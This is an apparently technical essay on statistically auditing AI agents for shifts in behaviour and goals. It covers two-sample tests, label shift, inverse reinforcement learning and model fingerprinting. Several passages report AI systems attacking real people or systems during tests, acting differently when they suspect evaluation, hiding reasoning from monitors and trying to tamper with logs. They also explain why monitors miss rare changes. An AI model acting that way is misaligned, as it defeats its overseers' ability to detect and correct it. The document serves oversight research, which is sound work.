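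Besides testing for a shift, a classifier can rank the held-out runs by the probability that each came from June. This ranking is probably its most useful output for an auditor, who can read the runs at the top, which are the most typical of whatever changed.

The classifier can also show which features it relied on. Hediger and colleagues drew 300 points from each of two distributions over five features. The distributions differed only in that the last two features were strongly correlated in one of them. Their random forest detected the difference, and its importance scores were clearly highest for those two features. When they instead used a weaker correlation among all five features, the test still detected a difference, but no feature stood out.

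*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) gives an auditor sentences describing how two models differ, instead of importance scores. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the two models and describes a difference it sees, such as a habit only one model has. A blinded test on held-out answers then checks whether the description distinguishes the models, with a correction for the number of descriptions tried. A description drawn from about 20 pairs is unlikely to mention something that happens once in 200 runs.

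### Dates, templates and other giveaways

Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran into the method's main weakness when they used it to judge image generators. Their tests on raw pixels distinguished generated pictures from real ones almost perfectly, whether the generator was good or bad, because all the generated pictures contained faint checkerboard patterns. The researchers got useful rankings only after describing each picture by features from a network trained on natural photographs.

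Agent logs are full of such patterns. If every record carries a date, the total variation distance between the March and June records is 1, and a classifier will reach 100% accuracy even if the agent hasn't changed. A version string in the header or a new prefix on order numbers has the same effect. Testers can delete these patterns once they notice them. Formatting is harder to delete because the agent produces it.

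Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how well such habits identify a model. Their classifier was 97.1% accurate at identifying which of five chat models had written an answer, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was 88.9% when the words were shuffled, and 73.1% when every word was replaced by a placeholder, leaving only the headings, bullets and bold type. The signal also extends beyond surface features, since accuracy stayed above 91% after another model paraphrased or translated the answers, and was 58.1% after it summarized them.

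The same researchers tried to distinguish answers one model produced under different sampling settings, which are among the most harmless changes an operator can make. Accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 59.6%. That is close to chance, but with 1,000 held-out answers, 53% accuracy is already enough for the test to detect a shift. An auditor should therefore look at the accuracy as well as the p-value.

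The closest evidence from real agent output comes from coding agents. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) identified five agents from their pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) with an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 97.2%. The most important feature for recognizing OpenAI's Codex was the multi-line commit message, the note attached to a saved change. A follow-up, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), overturned the interpretation that Codex writes more of these messages. Codex stands out for its brevity, and importance scores do not show whether an agent has more or less of a feature. Some agents also append lines that credit themselves as co-author, which makes a one-line message multi-line. For the agent Devin, the share of multi-line messages was 84% with those lines and 28% without them.

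Removing every line and name that identified an agent lowered the F1 score only from 0.973 to 0.947, because stylistic cues remained. Adding the code itself to the descriptions, commit messages and behavioral features did not improve identification with the main model. This should worry auditors, since harm done by a coding agent would usually be in the code.

In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 7.8 million commits for ones written by agents and found that most of the signal came from message length and change size. One of their detectors ranked a commit by Anthropic's Claude Code above a human one 78.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they compared only commits of similar size from the same project, programming language and month, the figure fell to 54.3%.

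Matching of this kind removes a known nuisance. In live logs, the largest nuisance is often a change in the mix of requests, and weighting can correct for it. Suppose brackets made up 80% of requests in March and 50% in June. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) describes a test that would count each June bracket run 1.6 times and every other June run 0.4 times. With these weights, every classifier has an expected accuracy of exactly one half if only the mix has changed. The tester must estimate the weights from data, and can't use them to compare runs on a kind of request that appears in only one of the months.

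### Black-box shift detection

These corrections all specify what the classifier should ignore, but we can instead specify what it should look for. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) starts with the example of a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. When a hospital installs it, it reports pneumonia in 0.1% of patients, and some months later in 5%. The classifier hasn't changed, so the X-rays must have, and the problem is to estimate how many patients are actually ill.

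The question has an answer under the *label-shift assumption*. Write $x$ for the input (the X-ray), $y$ for the true label (ill or healthy), $p$ for the old distribution and $q$ for the new one. The assumption is that

$$p(x\mid y)=q(x\mid y).$$

Pneumonia may have become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray as before, and so do healthy lungs. It follows that the classifier also makes the same mistakes at the same rates. If $\hat y$ is its prediction, then

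$$q(\hat y=i)=\sum_j C_{ij}\,q(y=j),\qquad C_{ij}=p(\hat y=i\mid y=j).$$

The table $C$ is the *confusion matrix*, which gives, for each true label, how often the classifier predicts each label. The tester estimates it from old data with known labels. If $C$ is invertible, two different mixes of true labels can never produce the same mix of predictions. The true labels have then changed in frequency if and only if the predicted labels have, so a two-sample test on the predictions is enough. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, though the test needs more data if the classifier is bad. The test also requires that every label in the new data occurred in the old data.

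To apply this to an agent, let $x$ be a trajectory and $y$ a type of behavior.

### A favoritism detector

Suppose that people have read a few hundred of the purchasing agent's runs and marked those in which it favored a supplier. A classifier trained on these catches 80% of the cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other runs. With "no favoritism" first and "favoritism" second, its confusion matrix is

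$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.2\\0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the agent shows favoritism in a share $s$ of its runs, the detector flags a share $0.8s+0.1(1-s)=0.1+0.7s$ of all runs. A rise in favoritism from 10% to 20% therefore moves the flagged share from 17% to 24%. The tester can also work backward from a flagged share of 24% to get $s=(0.24-0.10)/0.7=20\%$. If a detector flagged 40% of runs both with and without favoritism, its confusion matrix would have no inverse, and its flagged share would be 40% for any value of $s$.

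The detector's mistakes reduce the test's power. Detecting the change from 17% to 24% in 80% of tests takes about 520 runs on each side, compared with about 200 if people labeled every run correctly. However, longer notes no longer cause the test to report a shift unless they affect the detector's output.

The test can miss a new kind of misconduct. Suppose the agent starts splitting large orders to stay under an approval limit in 10% of runs, spread evenly across the existing kinds of run. If the detector, which was trained on no examples of this, flags these runs at the old average rate of 17%, the overall flagged share stays at 0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 17% = 17%. Lipton and colleagues prove that a change in the predictions always reflects some change in the inputs, whatever the assumptions, but they note that the inputs can change without changing the predictions.

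The detector can also miss more of the old misconduct. If favoritism doubles from 10% to 20%, but the new agent justifies its choices more plausibly, the detector might catch only 45% of it. The flagged share would then be 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 10%, which is again 17%.

Here the label-shift assumption has failed, and for agents it will often fail. There is no reason for a disease to look different because it has become more common, but an update that changes how often an agent favors a supplier will probably also change how it writes about doing so. Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the assumption by reweighting the old labeled examples to the estimated new mix and comparing them with the new data in a kernel test. If the two differ by more than sampling error, the assumption is wrong. In this example the flagged share is still 17%, so the estimate is still 10% favoritism and the old examples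 keep their weights. For an updated agent, however, the check would also react to longer notes, which returns the auditor to the original problem. It is safer to have people label a fresh sample of runs after each update and estimate the confusion matrix again.

### *Failing Loudly*

In 2018, Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating, moving and zooming the images, making adversarial changes (tiny alterations designed to fool a classifier), and removing images of one class. They varied the strength of the shift and the share of images affected, and gave each test between 10 and 10,000 new images. The table shows the percentage of simulated shifts that four of the methods detected.

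| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, one by one | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Probabilities from an image classifier | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| That classifier's single best guess | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Old or new, guessed by a trained classifier | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

The probabilities were the best representation overall, even though most of the shifts violated the label-shift assumption. The classifier two-sample test, in the last row, did poorly with 100 images or fewer because its classifier must be trained on the same small sample. Removing images of one digit or object and changing nothing else fits the theory best, yet this shift was among the hardest to detect. The best overall method detected it in 7% of cases with 200 images and in 70% with 10,000.

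They also proposed a way to tell harmful shifts from benign ones. A person labels the new examples that the old-or-new classifier most confidently classifies as new. If the image classifier makes many mistakes on these examples, the shift is considered harmful. This requires only about one label for every hundred to thousand images.

The procedure detected a difference between the training and test images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-10}$. Researchers had treated this split as random. Many of the images that most clearly showed the difference were sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open and centered in the test set. The difference did not harm the classifier.

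An auditor could do the same with an agent by checking the 50 runs that look most like June's for overpayment. This works if those runs are also the harmful ones. But if June's runs stand out because of their long notes, and favoritism occurs in 2% of them regardless of note length, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 runs shows it.

### Results on text and coding agents

Rabanser and colleagues left text for future work, and later results on text differ from theirs in how much data a classifier needs. After training on only 10 examples, Sun and colleagues' classifier identified which of four language models had written an answer 40.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It probably needed so little data because it started from a network that already represented text well. The differences between separately built models are also much larger than those an auditor usually looks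 for.

Evidence from coding agents supports the worry about label shift. Horikawa and colleagues trained detectors on earlier months and tested them on later ones. For GitHub's Copilot, the chance that a detector ranked an agent commit above a human one fell from 83% to 61% within ten months, as fewer of Copilot's commits carried a stock message template. It later recovered. Anyone using the old confusion matrix to estimate how much Copilot was writing would have mistaken a change in the template for a change in use.

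The blind spot for new behavior appears in their data too. They trained a detector on four agents and then tested it on commits by Claude Code, which was not in the training data. At the threshold chosen on the known agents, it flagged 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Their figures imply that it also flagged about 0.4% of human commits, so adding Claude Code, which made 6% of all commits in the test, would have barely changed the flagged share. The detector's underlying scores still ranked a Claude Code commit above a human one 70% of the time, so a test on those scores would have had a difference to detect. This agrees with Rabanser and colleagues' preference for probabilities over best guesses.

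## Why a change in trajectories and a change in goals can come apart

The tests described so far decide whether two samples of trajectories differ. An auditor usually wants to infer from the result whether the agent's goal has changed. That inference requires further assumptions, any of which can be false. If the test raises an alarm, the auditor must assume that the difference comes from the agent's policy rather than its environment, and that the new policy reflects a new goal. Concluding from the absence of an alarm that the goal is unchanged requires even more. A new goal would have to change the agent's behavior in the situations the tester sampled, in features the representation keeps, and often enough to detect.

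### The same agent in a different environment

Suppose the purchasing agent asks a person for help on 5% of requests for brackets and 30% of requests for office chairs. If brackets fall from 80% of requests in March to 50% in June, and chairs make up the rest, the share of runs in which the agent asks for help rises from 10% to 17.5%, even though its policy hasn't changed. With 400 runs a month, a test on that share would raise an alarm about 87% of the time.

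A change in the mix of tasks can also hide a change in the agent's policy. Suppose the old agent overpays on 2% of bracket orders and 10% of chair orders. If half its orders are for each, it overpays on 6% overall. The new agent overpays twice as often on both, at 4% and 20%, but if seven in eight of its orders are for brackets, its overall rate is still 6%.

Comparing brackets with brackets and chairs with chairs removes both errors, but it doesn't help when the environment changes for every request at once. If the catalog's search tool starts returning ten results instead of fifty, the agent will search more often in every June run, and there are no March runs with the changed tool to compare them with.

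Fixed probes with a frozen catalog solve this problem, but the simulated catalog has to handle any query and return the same results to both agents for the same query. A catalog that only replays recorded responses has nothing to return when the new agent enters a query the old one never tried, and an error message would change the rest of the run.

Even perfect probes can't reveal a flaw that appears only in a new environment. Suppose a supplier adds the words "preferred vendor, order here first" to its listings in May, and the agent has always obeyed such instructions. Overpayment in live use rises, although the agent's policy hasn't changed. Probes with March's listings correctly show no change in the policy, but they miss the flaw because those listings lack the new words.

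### A new policy with the same goal

The agent's goal may be the same even when the probes show that its policy has changed. If two suppliers offer an adequate bracket at the same lowest price, the agent meets its goal whichever it picks. If an update makes it always pick the first supplier listed instead of choosing at random, that supplier's share of such orders rises from 50% to 100%, but the firm pays the same price.

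Two-sample statistics also don't show the direction of a change. A test flags an agent whose overpayment falls from 10% of orders to 2% just as it flags one whose overpayment rises from 2% to 10%.

Harm is harder to interpret when the agent appears to hold a false belief. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model attempted to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so, which suggests a factual mistake. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The records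 of the original incident were not enough to determine whether the attack came from a false belief or from the model's goals, and the reruns settle this only in part.

The change is relevant to the agent's goals whether it comes from a mistaken belief or from the goals themselves. Knowing the cause still helps predict what the agent will do next, because correcting the belief would stop the harm only in the first case.

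### One policy, several goals

Conversely, agents with different goals can behave identically. Researchers have studied this most in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where the task is to infer an agent's goal from its actions. They represent the goal as a *reward function* $R(s,a,s')$, which assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$ and ending up in state $s'$. An optimal agent maximizes the expected sum of its discounted rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

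For example, the purchasing agent can order a part immediately from supplier C for $10, or spend a step comparing offers and then order from A for $8 or B for $9. The table gives two reward functions for this problem. Comparing offers earns no reward in itself.

| What the agent does | Reward for saving money | Reward for favoring A |
|---|---|---|
| Orders at once from C at $10 | 0 | 0 |
| Compares, then orders from A at $8 | 2 | 1 |
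| Compares, then orders from B at $9 | 1 | 0 |

With $\gamma=0.9$, the plan "compare, then buy from A" is the best plan for both agents, worth 1.8 to the thrifty agent and 0.9 to the one that favors A. Their trajectories are therefore identical, so a test that compares trajectories cannot detect the difference in their goals. If we draw the three rewards at random between 0 and 1, 30% of the draws lead to this same policy.

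Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly how much behavior leaves open. Take an agent that is optimal for $R_1$ and uses every optimal action at least sometimes. Its policy is equally consistent with $R_2$ if and only if there is a function $\Psi$ of the state such that

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R_2(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Psi(s')\bigr]\le\Psi(s)\quad\text{for all } s,a,$$

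with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under $R_1$. Here $\Psi(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ to an agent that maximizes $R_2$. In the example, $\Psi$ is 0.9 at the start, 1 after comparing and 0 once the order is placed. Comparing reaches 0.9 exactly and ordering from C falls short. Buying from A then reaches 1, and buying from B falls short.

Real agents act partly at random, which makes their behavior more informative about their goals. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent takes better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\beta A(s,a))$, where $A(s,a)$ is the action's value minus the best action's value and $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent favors better actions. With $\beta=1$, the thrifty agent would compare offers 86% of the time and the agent that favors A only 71%, so a two-sample test could distinguish them.

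Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of ambiguity remain even then. One is *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for some function $\Phi$. The agent gets a bonus for entering a state and loses it on leaving, so shaping never changes which policy is best, whatever the environment.

The other ambiguity, which matters more to an auditor, is that agents with different goals can behave the same way until conditions change. Suppose every supplier delivers late half the time. One agent receives a reward of 2 for each punctual delivery and 0 for each late one, and another receives the reverse. Both expect a reward of 1 from any order, so they place the same orders. Then one supplier improves until 90% of its deliveries are on time. An order from it is now worth 1.8 to the first agent and 0.2 to the second, so the second agent will start avoiding the only reliable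 supplier.

This case is an instance of a general theorem by Skalse and colleagues. The theorem concerns actions whose consequences have different probabilities in the old environment and a new one. For any values assigned to those actions, some reward function fits the old behavior perfectly and gives the actions exactly those values in the new environment. The proof relies on rewards that depend on what happens after an action, as a reward for punctuality does.

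All of these results also assume that the observer knows how the agent turns goals into actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) stresses that in practice the observer's model of this process is always somewhat wrong, and that the error can carry over into the inferred goal. The paper discusses human behavior, but a simple rule such as Boltzmann rationality would be at least as hard to defend for a language model.

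The difference between two goals matters to the firm only if they lead to different behavior in some situation that can arise in the job. The worry is that two goals will lead to the same behavior in the situations a tester samples but different behavior in others.

### Situations nobody sampled

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that acquired such goals by accident, in training set up to make this likely. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and is rewarded only for getting past obstacles and enemies to a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

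In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the game, defines this more exactly: the agent maximizes some other reward $R'$ everywhere, and this looks the same as maximizing the intended reward $R$ only in the training environments. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea to systems trained in other ways, and excludes plain incompetence by requiring that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation.

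Two of the other experiments produced less obvious substitutes. One agent was trained to find a yellow line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the color rather than the shape. Another agent was trained to open chests, using up one key per chest, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were worthless.

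If an agent that seeks coins is replaced with one that runs to the right, a test on standard CoinRun levels will probably not detect the change, because the coin is always at the end of the level and both agents run to it. If the right-seeking agent instead runs on standard levels in March and on levels with randomly placed coins in June, the test would immediately detect a change in trajectories. But the agent would be the same in both months, with a goal that was already wrong in March and became visible only on the new levels.

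Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior on levels where the coin's position was random. An auditor's tests need similar variety, but the auditor has to know what to vary. Even Langosco and colleagues, who built the levels, needed further experiments to establish that their agent was moving right rather than toward the wall behind the coin.

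Researchers have also deliberately trained models to behave normally unless a *trigger*, such as a code word or a date, appears in the input. Without the trigger, the altered model can match the original closely, much as an agent that favors a supplier only on parts above $10,000 matches an honest one on cheaper parts. Finding a trigger of even five words by blind search is impractical, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows $3.2\times10^{21}$ five-word sequences. A date is much easier to catch because it will eventually appear in the live logs.

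Being tested can itself trigger different behavior. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects this on nearly every probe, but less often in ordinary use, could change its ordinary behavior while its answers to the probes stay the same.

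The 96% figure covers cases in which the model considered the possibility, whether or not it then acted differently. The blogger cheema (2026) draws this distinction in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic says little about how often behavior changed. Anthropic does publish a related figure, based on tools that read the model's internal states. It judged that in 43% of audit transcripts Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. To correct the results of a probe, an auditor would also need the direction and size of the effect, which this figure doesn't give.

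Awareness of oversight can also cause false alarms. OpenAI found that its agents write markedly less visible reasoning when told that a monitor is watching, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the AISI findings. A firm that told the agent about its monitoring in June would therefore see a shift in the transcripts even if the agent's goals had not changed.

### What the representation discards

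Even if the tester samples the right situations, the representation $\phi(\tau)$ of a trajectory $\tau$ can omit the difference that matters. Suppose a careful agent asks for approval before paying an invoice, and a careless one asks afterward. Counts of tool calls show one approval request and one payment for both. If nothing else differs, a test on those counts cannot detect the change at any sample size, just as the kernel on tool names could not detect payments to a new account.

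The general rule follows from the definition of total variation distance. Any set of representations corresponds to a set of trajectories, so

$$\mathrm{TV}\bigl(\phi(P),\phi(Q)\bigr)\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Lipton and colleagues showed that a classifier's predictions can lose a difference between two distributions but never create one, and the same holds for any representation. Skalse and colleagues prove a counterpart for goals. If one object can be computed from another, the computed object leaves at least as much ambiguity about the reward. An agent's goal and environment shape its policy, the policy produces trajectories, and the tester reduces these to features and then to a p-value. Any ambiguity about the goal that enters at one stage therefore remains at all later stages.

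Adding the order of the calls to the features would expose the careless agent. But the tester can't add everything, because a test over many noisy features has less power to detect a small shift in a few of them.

Trajectories are an incomplete record of what an agent does, because they include its reasoning only where the agent writes it down, and frontier models increasingly don't need to. The same article reports AISI's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. If an agent compares two suppliers without writing anything, the trajectory doesn't contain the reason for its choice, so no feature can pick it up.

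Some agents can also access their own logs. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with logs of their runs, although their reasoning remained transparent and the evaluator METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning. Log tampering is especially harmful to a distribution test because the agent can remove exactly the entries that would have differed. Storing logs where the agent can't write to them avoids this problem.

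### The arithmetic of rare changes

A change may be visible in the representation and still be too rare for a general test. Suppose that in June a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs comes from a new distribution $H$ and the rest from the old distribution $P$, so that $Q=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon H$. The average features move by $\varepsilon$ times the distance from $P$ to $H$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,H).$$

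If 1% of runs change completely, the squared MMD is 10,000 times smaller than if all of them did. With a fixed kernel, detecting the change then takes on the order of 10,000 times as many runs.

Classifiers have a similar limit. Total variation distance shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so here it is at most 0.01, and the best possible classifier guesses the month correctly at most 50.5% of the time. By the power formula for accuracy tests, detecting an accuracy of 50.5% at the 5% level with 80% power takes about 62,000 held-out runs.

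If a tester knows that the change consists of payments to an account that the unchanged agent never uses, one such payment is enough to detect it. If 1% of June runs include such a payment, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ runs is $1-0.99^n$, which reaches 95% at about 300 runs. A tester who isn't sure that the payments were absent before can count them in both months. Five in June and none in March give a one-sided p-value of about 0.03, and about 670 runs a month are enough for 80% power.

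The gap between 670 runs a month and 62,000 in total comes from noise. Even the best classifier recognizes only the changed runs and can do no better than chance on the other 99%. Its accuracy includes all those guesses, while the counter leaves them out. In kernel terms, the counter uses a single feature, equal to 1 for a payment to the strange account, and its squared MMD is only $0.01^2=0.0001$. The counter is still powerful because this feature hardly varies when nothing has changed, so the small MMD is easy to tell from zero.

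Dilution also happens within runs. If the agent makes 100 tool calls per run and the kernel averages over them, altering one call in 1% of runs moves the average features by one ten-thousandth of the distance between the two kinds of call. The squared MMD is then 100 million times smaller than it would be if every call in every run were altered.

Serious incidents can be rarer still. Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents already known and no others as severe. That is about one incident per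 120 million transcripts, far too rare for a general two-sample test to detect.

The case also shows that a targeted search can miss incidents, because it detects only the events it is designed to count, in the logs it covers. Anthropic's first scan covered only about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The fourth incident was in a set of transcripts that the scan left out and that the company came across later, while assembling transcripts for METR.

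### Narrowing the set of possible goals

The results on ambiguity apply to an observer who only watches, but a tester can also intervene. Suppose the agent has always bought from supplier A, which has always been the cheapest, the first in the list and the fastest to deliver. A goal of buying from A, from the cheapest supplier, from the first one listed or from the fastest would explain this, and two probes can distinguish these four goals.

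| Goal | B is cheapest and fastest; A is listed first | B is cheapest and listed first; A is fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | buys from B | buys from B |
| Supplier A | buys from A | buys from A |
| First in the list | buys from A | buys from B |
| Fastest delivery | buys from B | buys from A |

Each of the four goals gives a different pair of answers, so the pair identifies the agent's goal, provided it is one of these four. An auditor can therefore run both probes before and after each update and test for a shift in the distribution of the agent's supplier choices. Because the test compares only those choices, a detected shift is evidence about the goal, and longer notes won't trigger an alarm.

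*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives a mathematical basis for such experiments. Each observed optimal policy constrains the reward function with a set of linear inequalities, and each new environment adds more. In the earlier problem with three options, 30% of random reward functions fitted the agent's behavior. Suppose B then lowers its price to $7 and the agent switches to it. If we also draw a random reward for that new outcome, only 7.5% of random reward functions fit both observations.

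Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely set the consequences of actions needs only a small, logarithmic number of experiments to learn everything about the reward that can be inferred from behavior. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the reward's scale and baseline, because multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or adding the same amount to each doesn't change which actions are best. Experiments also can't rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, since that is consistent with any behavior. If the experimenter can only choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

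The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in each environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists this, full observability and perfect generalization to new environments among the conditions for identifying a goal by experiment, and says that language model agents are unlikely to meet them. A less ambitious approach is to keep a range of candidate goals. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) computes a probability distribution over the reward functions that could explain a language model's outputs, and reports that the distribution narrows systematically over successive rounds of evidence.

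*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that observing an agent may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation without an experiment there. This holds even if the agent maximizes a known measure of success and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the observed environment. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure affects how well each works. It will soon meet patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed at one level, $z$. Two internal models of the disease fit all the existing data. Under the first, treatment 1 succeeds in 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 in 20%. Under the second, treatment 1 succeeds in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. The AI would choose treatment 1 if it used the first model and treatment 0 if it used the second, so its choice cannot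 be predicted from its goal and the existing data.

Bellot and colleagues derive a condition for ruling a choice out. With no other information about the patient, the AI is certain to prefer treatment 1 when

$$P_1(z,\text{success})+P_0(z,\text{failure})>1,$$

where $P_1$ and $P_0$ are the observed frequencies under each treatment. In the example the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Only 40% of the observed patients had blood pressure $z$, and among them treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. If those success rates held and the share of such patients were $q$, the sum would be $1.5q$, so the prediction becomes certain once more than two-thirds of the observed patients resemble the new ones. The same reasoning favors probes that resemble the situations an auditor is worried about, even if these hardly ever occur in the live logs.

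This approach is weaker when agents can recognize tests. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behavioral evidence alone may not identify an agent's goal if the agent's behavior depends on whether it believes it is being tested and the tester has only finitely many interactions. Varying the prices doesn't help if every variation looks like a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines whether models can tell evaluation from deployment, as well as whether they sabotage safety research. To make a test of the purchasing agent harder to recognize, the tester could submit a request for a $12,000 part through the firm's ordinary form, among the day's real requests, and cancel the order afterward.

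## Experiments with swapped models, retrained models and altered prompts

In controlled experiments, investigators can replace an agent's model, retrain it or rewrite its instructions, and count how often a test detects the change. They can also leave the agent unchanged and count the false alarms. Most of these experiments were designed to check whether a company serves the model it advertises, so they test for a change of model rather than a change of goal. They are still useful for auditing goals, mainly because they show how easily harmless changes trigger the tests.

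### Swapped and retrained models

Gao and colleagues simulated changes that a provider might make to a language model without telling its users. In each simulated audit, the model continued 25 Wikipedia passages for up to 50 tokens each. The passages were 100 characters long and in five languages. The reference was the published model at full numerical precision. The altered versions were either *quantized*, with weights stored in fewer bits to save money, or *watermarked*, with a slight bias in word choice that lets software recognize the text later.

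With an average of ten samples per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, the test using the Hamming kernel (which counts matching tokens at matching positions) had a median power of 77.4%. Power was much lower for the mildest change, storing the weights as 16-bit numbers, but failing to detect that change would matter little to an auditor looking for changes in goals. However, the test also had high power against watermarks, which are close to a standard example of a harmless shift because they change the wording and are meant to preserve the content.

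Replacing the whole model was easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test's power was 100% for every pair except some within Meta's Llama family, where it was about 75%. For these comparisons, the researchers had to use characters instead of tokens because models divide text into tokens differently. Using characters makes the test weaker.

The retraining experiment is more informative about goals. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B further on 1,000 examples, either Wikipedia passages or computer code, with a small learning rate. They then tested both versions on Wikipedia continuations. After one pass through the examples (42 training steps), the test detected the change in wording more than half the time, even when the examples were code, which seems irrelevant to continuing an encyclopedia article.

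This result suggests that retraining is hard to hide, because it leaves traces in text unrelated to the subject of the retraining. A business that secretly retrained a purchasing agent to favor one supplier might therefore set off an auditor's alarm on probes that have nothing to do with purchasing. But retraining the agent to write better code would set off the same alarm.

The size of the distance is only a weak guide to the difference in accuracy. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found that the estimated MMD between two versions of a model accounted for about 39% of the variation in their accuracy difference. Some pairs were far apart but almost equally accurate, often because both nearly always failed, one by writing incorrect code and the other by writing nonsense.

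### Telling models apart by their choice of tool

AgentProv, the test by Wang and colleagues, is based only on which tool an agent calls, not on the text. One probe asks the agent to schedule a team meeting and gives it four tools with identical descriptions, named create_event, schedule_meeting, add_event and book_calendar_event. The tools are listed in random order on each query so that a habit of picking the first one doesn't favor any particular name.

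The full test uses $K=20$ such templates with 50 queries each. Every answer becomes a row of zeros with a single 1 that marks the template and the chosen tool (a *one-hot* row), and the average of the rows is the model's fingerprint. If $\hat p_{ka}$ and $\hat q_{ka}$ are the shares of queries on template $k$ in which the two models chose tool $a$, the statistic is

$$T=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{a}\bigl(\hat p_{ka}-\hat q_{ka}\bigr)^2 .$$

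This statistic is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) for the exact-match kernel. The threshold comes from 1,000 shuffles within each template. Failing to call a tool and calling one in the wrong format also count as choices.

Wang and colleagues compared 36 open-weight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The test detected a difference in all 630 pairs of different models and in none of the 36 comparisons of a model with itself. (A 5% false alarm rate would produce about two false alarms in 36 comparisons, but getting none is well within chance.) The test also distinguished all 36 pairs among nine OpenAI models. With ten queries per template instead of 50, it still distinguished 94% of the open-weight pairs, but with five it distinguished only 66%.

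These differences are fairly small. The average $T$ between models of different families was typically around $15\times10^{-4}$, which is what we would get if about 12% of choices moved from one tool to another on every template.

AgentProv can identify models so well because its probes let them choose among several equally good tools. The task gives no reason to prefer any of them, so the choice reflects habits from training. If only one tool could do the job, most capable models would choose it and their fingerprints would look alike. Suppose the purchasing agent can place an order through either of two equivalent tools, submit_order and place_order. The part, the supplier and the price are the same either way, so the overpayment is too. A test of that choice could distinguish two models with certainty without providing direct evidence about which of them overpays.

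A test that raises an alarm after every model change, harmless or not, gives no information about the goal. An auditor can still treat the alarm as a sign that a safety check done on the old model may no longer apply.

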